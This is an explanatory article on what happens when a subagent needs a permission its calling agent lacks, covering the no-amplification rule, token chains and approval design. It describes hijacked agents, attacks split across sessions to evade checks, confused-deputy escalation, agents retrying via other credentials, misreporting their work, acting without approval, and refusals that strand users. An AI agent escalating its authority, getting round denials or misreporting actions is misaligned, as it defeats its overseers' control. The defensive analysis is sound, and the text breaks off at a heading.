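# When a subagent needs a permission its calling AI agent does not have

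## What happens when a subagent's task needs a permission its caller lacks?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model uses software tools to take actions it chooses, such as reading files, querying databases, sending messages or restarting servers. An agent can hand part of a large task to another agent. The agent that hands over the work is the *caller*, and the agent that does it is the *subagent*. The *human principal* is the person at the head of this chain, on whose behalf all the agents act. Each agent works under a *grant*, which is the set of actions and resources a principal has authorised it to use, and the limits on them.

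Under the *no-amplification rule*, an agent can give a subagent no more authority than it has itself. The rule becomes awkward when a subagent discovers partway through its work that it needs a permission its caller never had.

### From person to caller to subagent

Delegating a task means handing over some authority. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a framework paper from Google DeepMind, defines delegation to include the transfer of authority, responsibility and accountability. Its example of hierarchical delegation is an orchestrating agent that assigns a task to a subagent.

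*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, a survey by Zhou and Zhang (2026), distinguishes between terms that people often use interchangeably. *Authority* is everything a principal may access and bring about. A *permission* is a specific operation allowed within that authority. A *grant* gives an agent part of the user's authority under stated conditions. An *approval* is an explicit confirmation, from the user or a designated reviewer, that allows a sensitive operation or enlarges the grant.

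Being able to do something also differs from having the authority to do it. In *Governance of Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, a pre-draft from the Decentralized Identity Foundation, Bucci and Lu observe that rules, professional norms and accountability keep people from doing everything they technically could. Software goes to the limit of what it can do unless access checks stop it.

Those checks rely on credentials, which are data that a program presents to a service to prove its identity or permissions. An API key works like a password, while a token typically carries a list of permitted operations and an expiry time. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, separate authentication (identifying which agent is calling) from authorisation (deciding whether it may do this, for this person, now), because an agent can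 hold a valid token and still lack authority for a particular request. A credential can also permit more than the user granted. Zhou and Zhang describe a user who lets an agent send one summary to one recipient, Alice. The system turns this into a token with a generic permission to send mail, so the mail service correctly validates the token and has no basis for blocking the same summary from going to Bob.

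A subagent often gets its permissions from a configuration file. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a developer can write a definition for each subagent. According to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, each one runs with specific tool access and independent permissions. Anthropic also documents that a subagent inherits every tool available to subagents if its definition sets no limits on tools. Microsoft's sample definition for a database subagent lists its tools and connectors and assigns it a type, which can be read-only, review or autonomous.

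Engineers call narrowing a grant each time it is passed down *attenuation*, and it does not happen automatically. OAuth, the widely deployed standard for delegated access, has a token-exchange mechanism that can record who acts for whom at each hop, but *Bounded Agents* (2026) points out that nothing in the grant computes a smaller scope for each hop. An article from the technical publisher O'Reilly describes what happens when agent A delegates to B and B starts C. Each hop either reuses the original token, which carries more authority than the subtask needs, or has no token, so nobody can track what it was entitled to do.

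### A slow checkout

An on-call engineer at an online shop asks an orchestrating agent to find out why checkout is slow. The orchestrator has permission to read logs and to restart services in staging, a test copy of the site that customers don't see. It starts a diagnostic subagent and gives it only the permission to read logs. The logs suggest that the problem is in the payments service in production, the live site, and the subagent concludes that someone must restart it.

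Written as sets, with H for the engineer's own authority, C for the caller's grant and S for the subagent's:

- H = {read logs, restart staging services, restart production payments}
- C = {read logs, restart staging services}
- S = {read logs}

Each set is contained in the one above it, S ⊂ C ⊂ H. The missing permission, *restart production payments*, is in H but not in C or S. Even a good diagnosis from the subagent doesn't change this. Zhou and Zhang distinguish information that may inform a decision from a source with the authority to make it. A log file, or a subagent's reading of one, can support a request for the restart but cannot authorise it.

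The task may also be possible without the missing permission. Zhou and Zhang write Π_q(g) for the candidate plans that reach a goal g at a required quality q, A(π) for the permissions a plan π requires, and G for the permissions available under the current grant. The agent should look for a plan π in Π_q(g) such that A(π) ⊆ G. If it finds none, the system can propose a limited change to the grant, negotiate a reduced outcome or seek clarification.

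The engineer asked *why* checkout is slow, and reading the logs and reporting the cause answers that question while staying within S. If the engineer meant "make checkout fast again", no plan within C is enough, and a needed permission really is missing. So some apparent permission problems are really unclear instructions, and asking about the goal would resolve them. From here on, we assume the engineer wanted the repair.

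The need for this permission was hard to foresee, because no one knew the payments service was involved when the engineer typed the request. In conventional distributed software, programmers specify in code which component calls which. An agent assembles its steps at run time from natural-language instructions and whatever it has just read, so its plan is often incomplete when it receives its permissions, as Zhou and Zhang observe. Agents may also discover other agents at run time and start working with them, according to *Overlaying Governance* (2026). Bucci and Lu note that the people who write access policies may be unable to anticipate fully which permissions an agent will need.

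Giving the orchestrator broader permissions at the start would have avoided the shortfall. Surapani and colleagues object that broad credentials issued in advance create standing privileges, which suit agents poorly because an agent does not know beforehand which tool or resource its task requires. If the orchestrator had held the production permission all along, a mistaken diagnosis or a malicious instruction planted in a log line could have interrupted live payments without anyone's approval.

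### Who holds the missing permission

The remedy depends on where the permission sits. Small changes to the checkout example produce four cases.

| Case | What the work needs | Who holds that permission | Who can resolve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | Restart a staging service | The orchestrator and the engineer, but not the subagent | The orchestrator alone |
| (b) | Restart production payments | The engineer, but neither agent | The engineer |
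| (c) | Restart production payments | Only the payments team, outside the chain | The payments team |
| (d) | Restart production payments | The subagent, from another source, but not the orchestrator | Open: the subagent is able to act, but may it do so for this caller? |

Suppose the subagent needs to restart a staging service to reproduce the fault, and the orchestrator has that permission but did not pass it on (case a). Claude Code creates this situation by design. Its built-in Explore subagent can search a codebase, but Anthropic denies it the tools for writing and editing files, even when the main conversation has them. If a change is needed, the caller can make it or hand the job to the general-purpose subagent, which has every tool available to subagents. Neither option requires authority beyond the caller's own, so nobody else has to agree. Cases (b), (c) and (d) are harder because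 the caller has no permission to pass on.

In the example as first told, the engineer holds the permission and the agents do not (case b). Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent, which does operations work on the company's cloud, can face a similar situation. It runs under its own identity, which a customer can restrict to read-only roles. Microsoft's *Agent permissions in Azure SRE Agent* describes what happens when a user asks an agent restricted in this way to restart a service. The agent checks its roles, finds them insufficient, and requests authorisation to act with a person's permissions instead. Once the operation is complete, it goes back to its own identity. This agent deals with people directly, whereas a subagent's request has to pass through its caller intact to reach the engineer.

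In the same product, only users with the administrator role can authorise the borrowing of permissions, so a standard user who asks for a restart cannot approve it. In Microsoft's example, an engineer with the standard role asks for a configuration fix, the agent drafts a plan and stops, and a manager with the administrator role reviews and approves the plan. The agent then carries out the fix under its own identity, so it already had the technical means and lacked only approval. In the checkout example, the payments team might reserve production restarts for itself (case c). The engineer's consent would then not be enough, and the request would have to go outside the chain to the payments team.

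Finally, the diagnostic subagent might serve several teams, and the payments team might have given it the restart permission for that team's own incidents (case d). It could then restart the service immediately at the request of an orchestrator that could not, so S is no longer contained in C. O'Reilly's article presents this kind of arrangement as good design. In its example, a payer asks a bookkeeping agent to make a payment, the bookkeeping agent asks a banking agent to execute the transfer, and only the banking agent needs banking authority. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) lists much the same arrangement as a failure, the *confused deputy*, in which an agent without a permission gets an agent that holds it to act on an unauthorised request. The permissions are laid out identically in both cases. The difference is whether someone entitled to order the transfer actually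 ordered it, and whether the last agent can check.

### Four responses and two tests

An agent in a long workflow has to decide when to act, ask, wait, interrupt, refuse or transfer control, in the list that *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) gives. For a subagent whose task needs a permission its caller lacks, the practical choice comes down to four responses:

- It can refuse the step and report back.
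- It can make a *step-up request*, which asks a human for authority beyond the current grant.
- It can receive a *scoped token*, a credential that covers the one action and usually expires soon afterwards.
- The caller or the surrounding system can *reroute* the step to a different agent or person that already holds the permission.

These approaches can be combined. For example, a step-up request for the payments restart might lead to the subagent getting a scoped token, or to a member of the payments team doing the restart by hand.

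One test of any response is whether it lets the agents do more than the people behind them authorised. A token that allows a single restart of the payments service leaves the agents with little extra authority afterwards, whereas a production role that the orchestrator keeps for its next job leaves them with a good deal, even if the engineer had only this incident in mind.

The other test is whether legitimate work stalls. Work is legitimate if whoever controls the permission would have agreed to its use, and it stalls if it stops or waits anyway. Refusing every step outside the grant easily keeps authority from growing, but it can leave the user worse off. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (Bhatia and Neuman, 2026) illustrates this with a hypothetical flat rental. A user authorizes an assistant agent to pay a holding deposit, which the user forfeits if the application does not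 complete, and to send only the documents that the application requires. The assistant pays the deposit and then delegates document collection to the letting agency's agent, which demands the user's complete bank history and biometric identification. A security monitor detects the overreach and terminates the workflow.

The monitor has protected the user's data, but the user has lost the deposit, has no completed application, and gets a generic error message. Bhatia and Neuman note that a person facing the same demand could have negotiated, escalated the matter or accepted the privacy risk to save the money. The refusal blocked an illegitimate demand but also ended a legitimate rental. Because the case is invented, it doesn't show how often agents leave people in this position. It does show that timing matters, since the same refusal would have done the user little harm before the deposit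 was paid.

Asking a human can stall work too. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* notes that repeated approval requests burden users, and that escalation is ineffective when the person lacks enough context, time or expertise. For example, an engineer who gets a one-line request at 3 a.m. to restart the payments service may well lack all three.

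## What exactly does the no-amplification rule forbid?

Suppose the on-call engineer reads the subagent's diagnosis, agrees with it, and gives the subagent permission to restart the payments service in production. The engineer is entitled to do this, but the subagent can now do something that its orchestrator cannot. Whether that breaks the no-amplification rule depends on the version of the rule.

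The *strict form* requires a subagent's grant to be a subset of its caller's at every hop. If G₀ is the authority of the human principal and Gᵢ is the grant of the i-th agent below, then Gᵢ ⊆ Gᵢ₋₁ for every i ≥ 1. The *traceable form* requires every permission an agent uses to come from someone who held it and granted it for this task, whether or not the caller also held it.

After the engineer's direct grant, the subagent has {read logs, restart production payments}, while the orchestrator still has {read logs, restart staging services}. The subagent's set is not a subset of the orchestrator's, so the grant breaks the strict form of the rule. It satisfies the traceable form because the engineer held the permission and granted it for this incident.

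The traceable form also forbids some grants that the strict form allows. For example, the orchestrator might still have a production role from last week's job and pass the restart permission down to the subagent. Each grant would be a subset of the one above it, as the strict form requires, but nobody would have granted the permission for this incident. The table applies both forms to this variant and to the cases from the checkout example.

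| How the subagent comes to have a restart permission | Strict form | Traceable form |
|---|---|---|
| The orchestrator passes on its permission to restart staging services | Met | Met |
| The engineer grants the production restart directly to the subagent | Broken | Met |
| The payments team grants the production restart directly, for this incident | Broken | Met |
| The subagent uses a permission that the payments team gave it for the team's own incidents | Broken | Broken |
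| The orchestrator passes on a production role left over from last week | Met | Broken |

The strict form is easier to automate because a program can compare two lists of permissions without knowing the task. Someone checking the traceable form has to know the task and what the grantor meant to allow.

### Two ways to make the engineer's grant fit the strict form

The engineer could first widen the orchestrator's grant and then let the orchestrator pass the permission down. The orchestrator would then have {read logs, restart staging services, restart production payments}. That set contains the subagent's new grant and falls within the engineer's own authority.

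This conflicts with *least privilege*, the principle that each program should have only the permissions its job requires. The orchestrator now has a production permission that it doesn't intend to use, and it will still be running after the subagent has finished. It can also give the permission to any other subagent it starts. Longer chains make this worse. In a chain of five agents where only the last needs the permission, the strict form requires the other four to have it too.

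Alternatively, the engineer could attach the subagent directly to themselves. The engineer is then the caller under the rule, so the subagent's grant only has to be a subset of the engineer's authority, and the orchestrator gains no permissions.

That is better for least privilege as far as the orchestrator is concerned, but it loosens the limit on the subagent from the orchestrator's permissions to the engineer's. A subset check would therefore not catch an engineer who hurriedly granted too much. The orchestrator also can't narrow or withdraw the permission any more, so the engineer has to. And the orchestrator probably still tells the subagent what to do. If the subagent restarts whatever the orchestrator asks it to, the orchestrator effectively has the permission and the subagent has become a confused deputy. To avoid this, the engineer's grant needs to name the service and limit the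 number of restarts.

### A model of the strict form

*Bounded Agents* works the strict form out as a mathematical model, with software outside the language model to enforce it. The model describes an agent's scope with four sets, (R, A, D, X):

- R contains the resources the agent may touch.
- A contains the types of action it may take.
- D contains the classes of data it may handle.
- X contains pairs of action types that may not both occur in one session, such as reading a confidential document and sending an email outside the company.

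When one agent delegates to another, the software combines two scopes with an operation called the *meet*, written ⊓:

(R₁, A₁, D₁, X₁) ⊓ (R₂, A₂, D₂, X₂) = (R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂)

A subagent's scope is the meet of its caller's scope and the scope of the role that an administrator has defined for it. The meet keeps only the permissions that both scopes contain, so the three sets of permissions can only shrink. It can add prohibitions but not remove them. In the checkout example, a diagnostic role might cover logs and production payments while the orchestrator's scope covers logs and staging services. The meet would contain only logs. No role definition could give the subagent access to production payments, because the orchestrator's scope doesn't include them.

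The model's scope check tests actions and resources separately, so it is coarser than the sets in the checkout example, where each permission paired an action with a resource. Suppose the orchestrator needs to read the configuration of the production payments service and restart staging services. Its scope then has R = {production payments, staging services} and A = {read, restart}, so restarting production payments also passes the scope check, though nobody intended to allow it. To prevent this, an administrator has to use the model's optional map from each action type to the resources it may affect.

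Besides its scope, each session has a budget with six ceilings, which limit delegation depth, cumulative blast radius, irreversible effects, data sensitivity, work that crosses domains, and computing cost. The *blast radius* of a resource is a number between 0 and 1 that represents how much damage an agent could do through it. The organisation assigns this number when it deploys the system. A subagent's ceilings can be lower than its caller's but not higher, and whatever the caller has already used counts against them.

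The paper's main result about delegation, Blast Radius Monotonicity, is that the resources an agent can reach never increase from one hop to the next. Write b(pᵢ) for the blast-radius budget that agent pᵢ has left, which is its ceiling minus what has already gone. The agent can reach

BR(pᵢ) = R(pᵢ) ∩ {r : blast(r) ≤ b(pᵢ)}

and the theorem states that BR(pᵢ) ⊆ BR(pᵢ₋₁). The proof is short:

1. The meet guarantees that R(pᵢ) ⊆ R(pᵢ₋₁).
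2. The subagent's ceiling is no higher than its caller's, and it inherits its caller's consumption, so b(pᵢ) ≤ b(pᵢ₋₁).
3. Any resource that fits within the smaller budget also fits within the larger one, so the second set in the definition shrinks too.
4. Both sets in the intersection are subsets of the caller's, so the intersection is as well. The same argument applies at each further hop.

The second step fails if the subagent doesn't inherit the orchestrator's consumption. Suppose the orchestrator has a ceiling of 0.6 and has used 0.2, so it has 0.4 left. Both agents have a customer database in scope, but its blast radius is 0.45, so the orchestrator can no longer access it. A subagent with a ceiling of 0.5 that inherits the 0.2 has 0.3 left and can't access it either. If the subagent started from zero, it would have 0.5 left, and the orchestrator could reach the database by delegating.

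The theorem limits how far the damage can spread if an attacker takes over a subagent. It doesn't guarantee that the limit gets tighter further down the chain of subagents, because a caller may pass on all of its permissions.

### Approval in this model cannot add a permission

Before running any action, the software checks six conditions, all of which must hold. They cover the agent's identity, its scope and budget, the link to the current session, approval, a working audit log, and the purpose the user declared at the start.

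The approval condition applies to high-impact actions. The software scores an action by a weighted sum of how irreversible it is, how large its blast radius is and how sensitive its data are. If the score exceeds a threshold, the action needs a single-use approval token, valid only for that action with those exact parameters in that session.

An approval token can release an action that is already in the subagent's scope, but it can't add an action to that scope, because all six conditions must hold. If the engineer approves the production restart while the subagent's scope covers only logs, the approval condition holds but the scope condition fails, so the software denies the restart. The engineer's only option is to start a new session with a wider scope.

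Starting a new session can create a security gap because the software tracks prohibited combinations only within a session. If an agent reads confidential data in one session, the next session starts with no record of it. In the paper's adversarial tests, the software blocked 23 of 24 attack variants, and the one that got through split the attack across two sessions.

Other designs let an approval widen what an agent can do. According to *Bounded Agents*, the current version of Progent, a privilege-control system by Shi and colleagues, automatically applies changes that narrow an agent's policy but requires explicit approval for changes that expand it. That fits the checkout case better, because the engineer could approve an expansion mid-task. But Progent's guarantee covers one agent's policy over time and doesn't compare a subagent with its caller.

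### What enforcement costs

The paper reports tests on 3,154 instances, most of them from public benchmarks of attempts to hijack an agent with hidden instructions. Ninety-nine are delegation chains of two to eight hops, and the software gave the expected answer on all of them. This confirms that the code implements the rule, but the tests don't measure how often live agents in a chain would get stuck because of it.

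The author inserted the attacker's tool call directly into the agent's run, after its first legitimate call, to measure security without depending on how easily a model is fooled. Across 609 task-attack pairs on the AgentDojo benchmark, attempts to send data or money out succeeded 75–100% of the time without the defence and never with it. The success rate fell from 38.6% to 4.0% for destructive attacks, and from 90.5% to 12.1% for unwanted changes such as false calendar entries.

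This hinders legitimate work. The author ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 949 task-attack pairs from the same benchmark and counted how often it completed the user's task. In one setting, the software denied every action that needed approval. In the other, it simulated a human who approved any action that met all the other requirements.

| Kind of task | No enforcement | Approvals denied | Approvals simulated |
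|---|---|---|---|
| Office workspace | 96.2% | 81.5% | 86.7% |
| Banking | 68.8% | 50.0% | 58.8% |
| Travel | 59.8% | 55.7% | 60.0% |
| Slack | 73.0% | 56.5% | 60.0% |

Overall, the agent's task completion rate fell by 13.9 percentage points when approvals were denied and by 8.6 points when a simulated approver granted every request. Approval therefore recovered 5.3 points, a bit more than a third of the loss.

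These figures reflect all six conditions together, not just the subset rule. The checks on prohibited combinations and declared purpose can both block legitimate actions by an agent that never delegates. The benchmarks are also synthetic, and the simulated approver was never slow or absent. Even so, some of the lost tasks are to be expected in a system where nobody can add a permission mid-task.

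### Recording a chain does not narrow it

A system might instead try to control authority by recording who delegated to whom. OAuth Token Exchange, described in the previous section, does this with a field called "act", short for actor. The field names the party currently acting for the user and can contain another "act" field naming the previous actor, and so on up the chain.

But the record doesn't affect what the token permits. *Verifiable Attenuated Delegation for AI Agent Chains* (Asor, 2026) notes that, under the standard, a recipient is to consider only the token's top-level contents and the current actor. The earlier actors are listed for auditors.

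For the payments restart, the token might name the engineer as the user, "restart production payments" as the permission, the subagent as the current actor and the orchestrator as the previous actor. The payments service accepts or rejects the request based on the first three. The orchestrator's lack of this permission doesn't affect the decision, and the service couldn't consider it anyway, because the previous-actor field identifies the orchestrator but doesn't list its permissions.

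### How a service can check narrowing for itself

In 2026, several authors submitted Internet-Drafts that would let the receiving service check that every hop narrowed the grant. An Internet-Draft is a working document of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards. Anyone can submit one, it expires after six months, and it is not a standard.

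In Asor's draft, each delegation produces a new signed token that carries the permitted actions, any limits on them, an expiry time and a fingerprint of the parent token. The agent at the end of the chain presents all the tokens, and the service goes through these steps:

1. It verifies the signature on every token and confirms that the first one comes from a root it trusts.
2. It recomputes the fingerprint of each parent and compares it with the one in the child, so that nobody can substitute a broader parent.
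3. It confirms that the chain is no longer than the first token allows.
4. It confirms that each token's authority is a subset of its parent's.
5. It checks that no token has expired and that none outlasts its parent.
6. It confirms that the presenter holds the private key to which the last token is tied.
7. It looks for the tokens on a list of revoked ones.
8. It checks the requested action against the last token.

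The service denies the request at the first failure. It can do the whole check offline, because it never has to contact the server that issued the tokens and can keep a copy of the revocation list. However, it may accept a token that someone revoked after the service last updated its copy.

Asor's subset test also covers numerical limits. If a parent token limits a query to returning at most 5,000 rows, a child token with a limit of 1,000 passes and one with a limit of 10,000 fails. A child with no row limit also fails, because a missing limit counts as unlimited access. If the orchestrator issued the subagent a token for restarting production payments, the chain would fail at the fourth step, however good the diagnosis was.

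*An Attenuated Delegation Profile for Automated Agents* (Hassan, 2026) applies the same idea across companies. In the draft's example, a person asks an agent to arrange a car rental, the agent engages a second agent run by a different company, and the second agent calls the rental service. The person has no relationship with the second agent's company, so the rental service needs proof that the authority came from the person and that nobody along the way added to it. It must also be able to check this proof without contacting any of the parties.

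Hassan requires every permission in a child link to match one in its parent character for character, and one bad link invalidates the whole chain. Wildcards have no meaning, because services that interpret them differently could disagree on whether the same chain is valid. If a parent grants "restart:*", a child with "restart:payments" fails, even though a person would see it as narrower.

When a task needs more authority than the chain carries, the draft also requires that widening be a separate, explicit operation, visible to the person consenting, that produces a new root delegation instead of changing the existing chain. In the checkout example, the engineer would start a new chain, either through the orchestrator or directly to the subagent. Going directly to the subagent brings the strict form close to the traceable one. Authority can only shrink within each chain, and new authority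 enters only when someone who holds it starts another chain.

Neither draft reduces what the caller can do, so an orchestrator that passes on a narrow token still has its own broad one. Asor relies on short lifetimes, tokens that work only with the holder's key, and revocation to limit the danger. Hassan acknowledges the same problem and leaves it to other mechanisms.

Even with better tokens, a service can only check the chain that an agent presents. The diagnostic subagent described earlier has a restart permission from the payments team for that team's own incidents. It could present the chain that starts with the payments team, in which each link is properly narrower than the last. If nothing in that chain limits the permission to the team's incidents, the restart goes ahead at the request of an orchestrator that had no right to it. Offline verification therefore enforces the strict form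 within each chain of tokens, but not across everything an agent holds.

### The case against subset rules

A third Internet-Draft, *AAuth Protocol* (Hardt, 2026), proposes a new authorisation protocol for agents and drops the subset requirement for hops between independent services. Hardt has long experience of delegated access, having edited the 2012 specification of OAuth 2.0.

The draft's example is a flight booking. A traveller's agent asks a booking service for a ticket, and the booking service must charge a card through a payment processor to complete the sale. Neither the traveller nor the agent could make that charge directly, and neither has permission for it. Under a subset rule, the booking service therefore can't have that permission either, and the sale fails. Hardt concludes that a formal subset rule would prevent legitimate chains of delegation.

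AAuth instead puts two decisions at each such hop. The processor can have its own *access server*, which applies the processor's policy. A *person server*, which represents the user, checks whether the request fits what the user wanted. If the user has approved a *mission*, a description of the work in ordinary language, the person server checks the request against it. It can refuse the request or ask the user.

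The booking service must also present to the person server the token it received from the traveller's agent. This token is evidence of whom the booking service is acting for, but grants no permission by itself. In the September 2026 version, the booking service's access to the processor can't outlast this token, so AAuth keeps a subset rule for time but not for scope.

The June version explains why Hardt prefers judgement to a formal rule. A policy engine can decide whether an agent has permission to read data from a particular service, but not whether a $10,000 flight is reasonable for a weekend trip. Hardt argues that earlier attempts to write such judgements in machine-readable form across organisations did not scale, because the organisations would have had to agree on what each permission meant. The person server has context that other parties lack, including the mission, the agent's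 stated reasons and past actions, and a way to ask the user. The decision-maker behind it can be a person, an AI agent or an automated system, and the protocol doesn't prescribe how any of them should decide.

AAuth treats subagents differently from booking services. When an orchestrating agent starts a short-lived worker, the worker can't contact the person server directly. Its parent has to make the request, and the person server evaluates it against the parent's grant, as if the parent were requesting the permission for itself. If the user hasn't consented yet, they see the consent request as coming from the parent.

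For the payments restart, AAuth takes the first of the two routes described earlier, widening the orchestrator's grant, and has the same drawback. Subagents work under the user's consent to the parent, without a new prompt for each one, so another worker of the same orchestrator could obtain the restart permission without anyone asking the engineer again. The orchestrator can refuse or narrow such requests, but that is little protection if an attacker controls it.

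### Does the booking example refute the subset rule?

The example is convincing if permissions are names of technical operations. "Create a charge through this processor" is on the booking service's list but not the traveller's, so the traveller's list can't contain the booking service's.

It is less convincing if permissions describe effects. The traveller can't operate the processor's software but is entitled to spend money from their own card. A grant such as "spend up to $400 on a flight to Lisbon" could pass from the traveller to the agent and on to the booking service, and a charge of $380 would fall within it. The traveller has no access to the processor, but the booking company does under its own contract. The traveller and the booking company have each contributed authority, and a subset check could still govern the traveller's part. This case is close to O'Reilly's example, in which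 a banking agent needs banking authority that the agents before it lack.

That check works only if every party understands "spend up to $400 on a flight" in the same way. This is manageable within one company, but across travel agents, airlines and card processors it raises the problem of shared meaning that Hardt describes. So the example shows that simply comparing permission lists can make a new source of authority look like an unauthorised increase, but it doesn't show that authority must grow along the chain.

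### What each approach can guarantee

A subset check sets a limit that holds even if every agent below the root misbehaves. If the engineer's grant to the orchestrator excludes production payments, no sequence of messages among the agents can produce a valid token for those payments in that chain. The agents' explanations aren't an input to the check, so a persuasive one doesn't help. Two services that run the same check on the same tokens will also get the same result.

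Judgement at each hop offers no such limit. Suppose a judge wrongly approves one bad request in fifty, an attacker makes one bad request at each of five hops, and the errors are independent. The chance of at least one wrong approval is 1 − 0.98⁵, or almost 10%. The real error rate could be higher or lower, but what happens after an error matters more. Under a subset rule, even an agent with a wrongly issued grant can't exceed its caller's permissions. Under AAuth, the scope of the new permission doesn't depend on the old one, so only the resource's own policy can keep a mistaken approval from causing harm.

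An attacker may also be able to influence the person server's decision. Under AAuth, the agent proposes the mission and writes the justification for each request, so a hijacked agent supplies part of the evidence the server uses. The server also has its own record of what the agent has done.

Other parties can do little to check the decision. *AAuth Now Has a Mission Layer*, a commentary on an early version of the protocol, objects that a mission's scope still centres on a text description and so isn't a portable model of authority. Hardt intends this, arguing that only the person server has enough context to interpret a mission. The September version also removes the "act" field, so a payment processor no longer sees who came earlier in the chain. The processor has to trust the person server, which keeps that record.

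In the June version, a request could bypass the person server if the user had approved no mission and the earlier token came from an access server. The access server then decided alone, based on the resource's policy. The September version sends every chained request to the user's person server.

However, a subset check can't determine whether a permitted action is a good idea. In the *Bounded Agents* evaluation on InjecAgent, another benchmark of hijacked agents, the software blocked all 544 attempts to steal data by combining a permitted read with a permitted send. But 60.4% of the 510 attacks that needed only one harmful action succeeded, because that action was within scope. In the AgentDojo runs, 14 of the 18 attacks that got through used the same type of action as the user's real task. A judge who knew what the user wanted might have refused them.

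The subset limit also gives little protection when the original grant is too broad. If the engineer has administrator rights over the whole shop and passes them all to the orchestrator, a subagent that inherits them satisfies the strict form of the rule and can still take down every service. A person server could ask why an investigation of slow checkout needs permission to delete a database.

A system can use both. Where agents work for the same organisation and describe permissions in the same terms, as in the checkout example, a subset check can set the outer limit and a person or reviewing model can judge individual actions inside it. The booking service's charge needs judgement because the service's access to the processor comes from a separate contract, and the traveller's grant contains nothing to compare that access with.

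## When should the subagent refuse, and do AI agents actually stop?

A subset check or a reviewer can turn down a request, and the subagent then has to decide what to do about the rest of its task. Suppose the diagnostic subagent has read the logs, concluded that the payments service in production needs a restart, and called the restart tool. An orderly refusal goes like this:

1. The *enforcement point*, which is the software that checks each tool call before it runs, compares the call with the subagent's grant and finds no matching permission.
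2. It blocks the call before it reaches the payments service and returns a denial to the subagent.
3. The subagent stops that step and continues with any work that doesn't depend on it.
4. The subagent keeps what it has finished and reports the refusal to the orchestrator.

The first two steps happen outside the language model, so they work even if the model misreads its instructions. The last two depend on the model and on the framework that runs it.

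*Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents* (Deng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives a strict definition of stopping, called *refusal safety*. After someone denies an effect, it must not occur, even if the agent later reverses it. The agent must also complete whatever the person approved, if that is still possible. If the engineer approves a restart in staging and denies the one in production, a subagent that abandons both fails this second requirement.

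### What a useful refusal contains

The report to the orchestrator should give the action, the missing permission, who could grant it, what the subagent finished, and whether a retry can help. In the checkout example, it might read:

> This subagent did not restart the payments service in production because neither it nor the orchestrator has the permission *restart production payments*. The on-call engineer can grant it. The log analysis is complete. Payment requests have been waiting for free database connections since 02:14, and a restart would probably clear them. Nothing in production has changed. Repeating the call will fail unless the permission is granted.

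The orchestrator can now determine that it can't fix the problem itself and that nobody has to read the logs again. Reporting what has already been done matters even more after an irreversible step. In Bhatia and Neuman's flat rental, the user got a generic error message when they needed to know that they were about to lose a deposit.

The enforcement point can fill in the action, the missing permission and the answer about retries from its own records, and it can look up who may grant the permission. The subagent has to supply the diagnosis. Keeping these sources apart is useful because a model can misreport what it did.

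A vague error such as "request failed" could mean a missing permission or a brief network fault. Retrying makes sense after a network fault but not after a denial. HTTP already has separate status codes for a refused request (403) and a temporarily unavailable service (503). If a tool reports both as "request failed", the agent may keep retrying, or look for another tool or credential that achieves the same result.

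A silent wait is worse in some ways, because there is no error to investigate. *When AI Subagents Call MCP Tools, Who Owns the Permission Decision?*, a post from the authorisation vendor Permit.io, describes a subagent that requests a sensitive tool requiring the user's consent. The platform doesn't pass the request on, so the subagent waits indefinitely. The orchestrator appears stuck, and operators can't tell whether someone denied the request or nobody saw it. The post recommends a time limit after which the request counts as denied, a definite reason for the denial, and a next step that the parent agent can see. The parent also has to learn of the denial, as it does in OpenAI's coding agent Codex when an approval fails.

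### When refusal is the final answer

Refusing doesn't change any grants. If the subagent's grant was a subset of the orchestrator's before the call, it still is, so refusing satisfies the strict form of the no-amplification rule. It also satisfies the traceable form, because nobody uses the missing permission and there is nothing to trace.

This assumes the enforcement point treats the call as unauthorised. It may not if the subagent holds the payments team's restart permission. The refusal then has to come from the subagent itself, or from a check that has a record of which incident the restart is for.

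After most refusals, the caller can still ask for the permission or find someone else to do the step. But sometimes the work should end there, such as when somebody withheld the permission on purpose. For example, the payments team might have banned restarts during a weekend sale. If the caller then requested approval, it would be asking people to reverse a decision they had already made, perhaps late at night and with less information. An access policy can avoid this by listing forbidden actions separately from those it doesn't cover, so that the refusal says "forbidden until Monday" instead of naming someone to ask.

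The refusal also stands for the time being if no approver is available in time. The subagent hands over its diagnosis, and the restart waits until morning. This follows the rule but leaves customers with a slow checkout. The fall in completed tasks in the *Bounded Agents* tests suggests that such losses can be substantial.

Sometimes the step isn't necessary. If the engineer only wanted to know why checkout was slow, the subagent should drop the restart without bothering anyone.

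### Do agents stop when someone says no?

In recent tests, AI agents almost always stopped. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) gave agents a standing policy that specified which actions needed approval, along with tasks involving files, calendars, messages and configuration. In one task, permanently deleting a draft report needed approval. When an agent asked, a script approved the action, denied it or approved a modified version, such as moving the report to the trash. A checker then inspected the resulting state instead of relying on the agent's account.

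In 268 episodes with a denial, models from five families never took the denied action, though the true rate could still be as high as about 1.4%. When the policy required them to ask for approval, the models acted without it in only 2 of 600 cases.

Deng and colleagues tested three newer models, GPT-6.1-Sol, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Claude Haiku 5.5, on simulated retail orders. They ran each of 100 cases twice per model, once with an approval and once with a rejection. The denied effect did not occur in any of the 300 runs with a rejection.

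However, the software around the model can carry out an action after a person rejects it. Deng and colleagues also replayed public workflows built with n8n, a tool for chaining automated steps, some of which pause for human approval. They could compare approval with rejection in 59 workflows, and four of them still performed the protected action after a person chose "Reject". Three never checked the answer before sending a customer reply, queuing a video or publishing a social-media post. The fourth took its rejection branch, but that branch recorded the item as approved.

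Agno, a framework for running agents, showed a timing problem in tests. A user approved a bank transfer, then sent a follow-up message withdrawing that approval and approving a different transfer. In all four such episodes with each model, Agno executed the first transfer before processing the follow-up message. The withdrawal was only text in the conversation, and the framework still held the original approval. When a user says no, the software therefore has to cancel the pending action as well as inform the model.

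None of these results come from a full chain of agents. In the closest test, a small one by Deng and colleagues, an agent handed approved banking work to a specialist along with an earlier denial. Out of 16 episodes per model, including controls, approved work went undone in seven with Claude Haiku 5.5, one with DeepSeek and none with GPT-6.1-Sol.

### Some agents keep asking after a yes

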